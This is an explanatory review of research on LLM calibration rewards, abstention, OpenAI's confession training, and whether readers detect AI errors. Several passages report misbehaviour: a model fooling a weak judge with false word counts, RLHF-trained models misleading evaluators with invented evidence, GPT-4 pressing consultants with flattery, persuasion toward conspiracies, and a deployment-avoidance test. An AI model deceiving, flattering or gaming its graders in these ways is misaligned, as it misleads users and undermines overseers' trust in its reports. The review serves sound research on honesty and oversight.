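Outside checks catch some of a model's errors, but they cover only part of most long answers. Developers can also train the model to state lower confidence when it is likely to be wrong, decline questions it can't answer, or report its own faults.

### Why right-or-wrong rewards hide doubt

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. A right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, point out that this reward encourages guessing, as do the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues criticise. The reward also doesn't depend on the confidence the model states, so it doesn't encourage the model to report doubt.

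A common training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are wrong, they all score 0, so the model learns nothing from that question, not even to be less confident.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics in this way. Its average confidence on AIME competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy rose too, so calibration improved on one measure. Across five mathematics tests, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.44 to 0.37. But its AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.53, barely better than chance, so the stated confidence became less useful for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

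### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and add a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. For an answer with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

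$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the average reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The average reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.36 if the model states 60%, 0.20 if it states 100%, and 0 if it states 0%. For an answer with a 30% chance, stating 30% gives an average reward of 0.09.

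*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) connects this reward to abstention. Suppose a system shows an answer only if the model's confidence is at least $t$. A right answer then earns $1-t$, a wrong one loses $t$, and a withheld answer earns 0. These are the penalties Kalai and colleagues proposed for benchmarks, with every score multiplied by $1-t$. Adding up the scores over all thresholds and doubling the result gives

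$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt = 2cq - q^2 = R$$

RLCR therefore rewards a model for doing well at every threshold at once, instead of at one that the developer picks in advance.

Training needs to reward correct answers as well as calibration. With a reward for calibration alone, the best expected reward is $-p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on calibration alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so it was perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy.

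The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but its penalty has no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right expects a score of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 even if it reports 50% confidence, so it would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. Damani and colleagues saw this happen in a small experiment where the model had to guess the next draw from an unknown distribution over five options. With the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid answer nearly every time, while with the Brier score it was right 34% of the time. But on ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version did not have this problem and was only slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

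### Results on familiar and new questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on HotpotQA and on mathematics problems with numerical answers. HotpotQA asks factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs, and the researchers removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the training examples. They then tested each model on questions like those it was trained on and on five or six other sets, including trivia and graduate-level science.

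| Trained on | Reward | Familiar: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | New: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | None (base model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
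| Mathematics | Right or wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

On familiar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration while barely reducing accuracy. Its AUROC was more modest, so many wrong answers still had higher confidence than right ones. On new questions, its ECE was still high, at above 0.2, although the ordinary reward left the model worse calibrated than before training. The RLCR-trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

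RLCR models write a short analysis of their uncertainty before stating a confidence. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis only lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Training a model's stated confidence may also make voting among its answers more accurate. Damani and colleagues report that voting among an RLCR model's answers gave the right result more often when they weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence in that answer. Althoubi found no significant gain from weighting votes, but none of those weights came from confidence trained this way.

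Later attempts to use the method have been less successful. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a run on Qwen3-14B with a similar reward, where average stated confidence stayed at 0.91 to 0.93 for 437 training steps while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper's own method, which uses supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, reached an ECE of 0.03 from the same starting point. The failed runs had little tuning, so they show only that the method can be hard to get working. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that RLCR and three related methods still gave high confidence to most mathematics answers, and that RLCR almost never stated very low confidence.

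### Separating confidence from reasoning

Ma and colleagues found that RLCR can reduce accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, which has only 30 problems, Qwen3-8B was right 40.0% of the time after ordinary training and 32.8% after RLCR. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, the figures were 32.0% and 26.7%. Across the five mathematics tests, the RLCR model averaged 56.5%, while the ordinary model averaged 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence and 60.4% when it only had to answer.

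They attribute the loss of accuracy to a conflict between two aims. An overconfident model can lower its average confidence by stating lower confidence in the same answers, or by giving low-confidence answers more often. Those answers are more likely to be wrong, so the second method makes the model less accurate.

Their method, DCPO, therefore splits each response into two parts. The reward for a right answer changes only how the model writes its reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it writes its confidence. The target for the confidence combines whether this answer was right, scored 1 or 0, with the share of right answers among eight attempts. If six of the eight are right and these two values count equally, the target is 0.875 for a right answer and 0.375 for a wrong one.

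DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the mathematics tests. Its ECE was 0.13, close to RLCR's 0.14, so its main advantage is in accuracy. Its theoretical weakness is that it penalises the absolute gap between confidence and target, which is not a proper scoring rule. If the target were only the outcome, a model with a 70% chance of being right would do best by stating 100%. DCPO's target also includes the share of right attempts, which reduces this incentive but does not remove it.

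Separate rewards may not be enough if the model learns to judge its answers only after it has finished learning to answer. Damani and colleagues took a model that had already completed ordinary training and applied a calibration reward only to its analysis and confidence. The resulting model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.08, but its AUROC was only 0.53. They suggest that the finished model was a poor starting point and that learning both skills together helps.

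These methods give one confidence for one short answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends RLCR to several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning, which is closer to what a reader of a long derivation needs. But to reward calibration on every step, developers would need a reliable label for every step, which is also difficult to get when training process reward models.

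### Adjusting confidence on new questions

Calibration learned on one subject may not carry over to another. Zhang and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics and found that the model was well calibrated on other mathematics problems. But on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from search queries, its ECE was 0.73, compared with 0.87 for the untrained model, so the training had helped very little there.

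TTCL continues training on the new questions and uses agreement between the model's own samples as the target for its confidence. This lowered the ECE on Natural Questions from 0.73 to 0.29, which still leaves an average gap of 29 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

How well TTCL works depends on how well agreement among a model's attempts predicts correctness. Zhang and colleagues prove that its training objective differs from the ideal one by at most $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the average gap between an answer's share of the attempts and its true chance of being right. If a model makes the same mistake in every attempt, the gap for that question is close to 1, and TTCL trains the model to be certain of a wrong answer.

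### Learning to decline

Models cannot answer some questions with any confidence. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the vet has prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark has 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including ones with false premises, missing information or no known answer. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out the problem.

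In tests, two reasoning models were more accurate on answerable questions than the models they were built from, but abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where the models had the most reasoning training. When a problem lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it. Giving a model more tokens to reason with raised accuracy but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse.

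The comparison covers only two reasoning models, but evidence from the Tülu 3 family of models supports the same conclusion. Its developers published a version after each stage of post-training. Supervised training and training on human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, made it worse. An automatic judge decided which replies were abstentions, and it agreed with human labels in 88% of cases.

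Reasoning models often seem to detect when they should abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of uncertainty in the chains of thought than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't reflect this. Training or instructions might prevent these confident errors. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt listing the situations that call for abstention helped both reasoning and non-reasoning models abstain when they should, with little unnecessary abstention.

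*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Some later models decline to answer more often, as gpt-5-thinking-mini did on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA questions all have answers, so this result shows that the model declines more often when it lacks a fact. It doesn't test whether the model detects questions that leave out necessary information. In First Proof, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did not point out a gap in any of its five failed solutions. Progress on short factual questions may therefore not extend to underspecified problems or long proofs.

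Abstaining too often is also a problem, and benchmarks can understate it. Suppose a model declines 80% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. If half the questions are unanswerable, as in the datasets where the researchers paired each question with a copy that lacked its context, 89% of the model's abstentions are appropriate. If only 5% are unanswerable, which may be closer to everyday use, 30% of its abstentions are appropriate, and the other 70% leave users without answers to answerable questions.

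Rewarding abstention can also interfere with learning. Damani and colleagues trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. When they made it answer and state its confidence on HotpotQA, its ECE was 0.31, ten times that of a model trained with RLCR. With the abstention reward, a model learns only whether its chance of being right is above 50%. They add that a model that learns to decline hard questions may never learn to solve them because it stops attempting them.

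### Confessions

A model could also answer as usual and then report what was wrong with its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a system message prompts a version of GPT-5 Thinking for a "confession" after it answers. The model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, reports whether the answer met each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

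A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then confesses keeps any reward it gained by cheating and earns more for the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line that the model can use to report itself.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the first had only 11 words. In its confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong.

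OpenAI used this kind of task to test what happens when the judge is easy to fool. The judge was bad at counting, and during training the model learned to deceive it with false labels. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, and the model eventually confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had broken the instructions. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is the easier way to earn the reward, because a model that knows what it did can describe it, and the judge can check a fault once the confession identifies it. The argument is weaker for a confession that reports no faults, because the judge would have to check the whole answer to verify it.

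OpenAI reports an average 4.4% probability, across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, that the model broke its instructions and did not confess. This seems to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model broke its instructions. If it broke them in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those. The experiment was small, and OpenAI calls it a proof of concept.

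Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after an improved version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective, instead of only expressing uncertainty. Its confessions seemed to get worse on one test, which gave it a reason to answer badly because a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of these cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

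Confessions are of limited use against confident errors, mainly because a model can't report a mistake it hasn't detected. OpenAI found that almost all missing confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not detected its mistake. In the catering estimate from the first section, a model that calculated 120 × 12 as 1,240 and didn't detect the error would report that the total was correct. It might confess to inventing a citation if it recognised that it had no source, or to leaving a gap in a proof if it had tried and failed to fill it. Barak and colleagues add that confessions have a fixed structure and may miss kinds of fault that nobody thought to ask about.

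### Comparing developers' figures

Developers publish their own measurements of false claims when they release models, but they don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI compared how often GPT-5 and o3 hallucinated, while Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used a net score that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Two imaginary models, each asked 100 questions, show why this difference matters.

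| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 60 / 10 / 30 | 80 / 10 / 10 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 10% | 10% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 14% | 11% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 50% |
| Net score | 50 | 70 |

Model B gives the same number of wrong answers as model A and 20 more right ones. Yet its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it (fourth row), is twice as high. A lower rate in a new system card, the report a developer publishes with a model, could mean that the model knows more or abstains more, or that the developer has changed the definition or the questions. The counts of right, wrong and declined answers on the same questions would distinguish between these explanations.

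With long answers, developers must also choose whether to measure the share of claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one false claim, which can be much higher.

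## Do readers notice the errors, and what helps them?

When an error gets past training and outside checks, the reader often has only the text to judge it by. In *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O’Laughlin (2026) separate three things that research often confuses: scepticism (recognising that an answer is wrong or may need checking), verification (consulting another source) and reliance (using the answer in a decision). A reader can doubt an answer and still use it, so participants in an experiment who trust answers less do not necessarily make better decisions.

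### Judging an answer by its text

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

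The 122 participants who read ordinary explanations did little better than chance at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers, so most of that information did not reach readers. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging answers on it.

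For the other 179 participants, the length of the explanation varied from question to question. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The briefest was a single sentence with no reasons, such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident when explanations were longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no real difference as if there was one.

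Even the long explanations were only a paragraph, and Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the result applies to longer answers. A ten-page derivation gives readers more to check, but it also contains more of the detail that raised confidence in this study.

### Fluent, friendly and wrong

Eloquence can make up for errors in readers' ratings. According to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, users rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. The users may still have noticed the errors, because the ratings would also be equal if errors lowered them as much as eloquence raised them.

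*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new health assistant. The chatbot gave every participant false information. One of its claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

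A pleasant manner may not always have this effect. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and concluded that the AI's politeness made them less susceptible to false answers (*Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*). Politeness differs from a conversational style, so the two results need not conflict.

Wrong answers from an AI can also make people more confident. PCWPlus' *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek* describes a 2026 preprint by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, with five experiments and 3,132 participants. Participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People who had advice from an AI that was often wrong gave a third as many right answers and were more than twice as confident. An AI can mislead people unusually easily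 on such questions, because few remember the details clearly enough to contradict it.

### Does training on human approval make errors harder to spot?

If developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, it may learn to look right instead of being right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in two small models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human approval.)

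In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another from general preferences between chatbot replies. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing two simple tests, used as a substitute for the checks people make. Ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it.

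| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before / after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before / after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs after the models were trained than before (558 seconds against 540).

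The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled programs with fewer separate functions. Evaluators could not follow the logic, so they relied on a few tests, which wrong programs often passed.

Later work casts serious doubt on the comparison before and after training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the code. The software cut inputs short, and Chandna and colleagues argue that a model that can't learn to be right will naturally learn to be persuasive. They re-examined only the reading task with general preferences. On that task, a newer base model and some minor fixes removed the effect. Correcting the main bugs reversed it, and training then seemed to make the model much more accurate. The software also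 cut short about 35% of the programming prompts, but Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but their work removes the best measurement of how strong the effect is under ordinary training. Even before training, evaluators accepted 30% to 47% of wrong outputs, and these figures don't depend on the disputed step. The time limit probably explains part of this. Evaluators had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

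### What happens when a reader objects

A reader who suspects an error can ask the model to justify its answer. Researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick studied this with consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) reports on 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's suggestions, over 4,339 prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) puts the number of consultants at 244, which may be everyone in the study, including those who did not challenge the model.

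GPT-4's replies escalated in three stages. The first replies added statistics and other information that supported its original conclusion. When consultants pressed further, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. Later replies used a wider range of appeals to GPT-4's credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that so much unrequested data and analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

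Downes objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the business case may have no correct answer. If so, a model that defends its recommendation may not be defending an error. Walsh writes that GPT-4 pushed suggestions even when they were wrong, but does not say how many consultants gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

Models can also abandon correct answers. When Zhang pushed open models to revise their answers to reading questions, the models changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Because a model may defend a wrong answer or give up a right one, a reader who challenges it learns little from the reply unless it contains something they can check elsewhere.

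Readers also cannot rely on false arguments being less persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model told to argue either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. People rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative. However, later corrections reversed that model's effect, and an instruction to give only accurate information made it much less persuasive. These models had permission to lie, so the experiment concerns deliberate deception. An instruction to be accurate would not restrain a model that makes an honest mistake, because the model has not detected the mistake.

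### Warnings and expressions of doubt

The evidence on general warnings is mixed. In an experiment with 419 people, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a warning helped people detect hallucinations without making them doubt genuine answers. But in *AI talking science*, a study with 508 participants, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues found that adding a disclaimer about a chatbot's training data to information on nanoparticles in sunscreen had no significant effect on trust or credibility. A warning on every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong, so it helps only if it leads people to read more closely or check.

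The Penn State experiment supports this. Some participants saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had to click a button that checked the information, and others could choose whether to click it. According to McVerry, the icon alone was not enough, and trust fell only among people who clicked. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, but this can't explain an effect in the group that had to click.

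Readers learn more from doubt about a particular answer than from a general warning. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants gave lower estimates of the chance that an answer was correct when its explanation began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's own confidence. For these responses, participants were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

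Although participants could recognise doubtful answers, their decisions did not improve, because the answers they chose instead were no more accurate on average. They also had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

Sunnie Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine, in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. When the AI's answers began with first-person doubt, people agreed with them less often and their own answers were more accurate. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

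Both results depend on answers expressing more doubt when they are more likely to be wrong. Models are often overconfident about hard questions, so their answers can include "I am sure" when a reader most needs a warning.

### Marks, sources and answers that are easier to check

Readers of a long answer also need to know which passages to doubt. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested highlighting in AI-written code with 30 programmers. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability was no more helpful than leaving the code unmarked. A low probability may reflect only unusual wording. Programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights showed which tokens a separate model predicted a programmer was most likely to edit. But highlights can mislead readers who assume that everything unmarked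 is safe.

Links to sources also helped in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a 2025 experiment with 308 people by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a small verifier alongside a larger model, which learned to write solutions that the verifier would accept. These were correct when the model was in a "helpful" role and incorrect when it was in a "sneaky" one. As training progressed, people with little time became better at judging whether the helpful solutions were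 correct.

With this method, the model gained only about half as much accuracy as one trained just to give correct answers. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, so the method can produce errors that are harder to spot.

### Working before reading

A reader who has already thought about a question has something to compare the answer with. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient swaps that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simply showing an explanation did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave the lowest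 ratings to the designs that most reduced their reliance on wrong advice.

A full independent solution would defeat the purpose of asking a model, but a rough one may be enough to catch an error. In the catering estimate from the first section, the food costs 40 × 3 × 12 = 1,440 euros and the room costs 600, so the bill is 2,040 euros before the service charge. A reader who works this out can tell that the model's total of 2,024 euros is wrong without checking any of its steps.

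### A checking order for one long answer

The experiments suggest an order of work for a reader with limited time, although none of them tested the whole sequence.

1. **Restate the question before reading the answer.** Write down its conditions and, if possible, a rough answer or a limit that the result can't cross. People who decided before seeing advice relied less on wrong advice. The restated question also helps to catch an answer to a different problem, a common fault in First Proof.
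2. **List the claims on which the conclusion depends.** For each claim, ask whether the conclusion would survive if it were false. Ignore how much space the answer gives it, since length raised confidence without helping people spot errors. First Proof's expert referees often found the easy parts worked out in detail and the hardest step rushed.
3. **Check those claims first, and outside the conversation.** Open the cited page and look for the claim itself, run the calculation again, or ask someone who knows the subject. GPT-4 met the consultants' challenges with more argument, and the option to verify reduced trust in false health claims only among people who used it.
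4. **If a claim fails, stop and trace what depends on it.** Everything that relies on it is suspect, as after step 2 of the catering estimate.
5. **Use any remaining time on the rest, starting with passages that express doubt or carry a mark.** People judged answers better when the wording reflected the model's confidence. A passage without such signs still needs checking if anything important depends on it.
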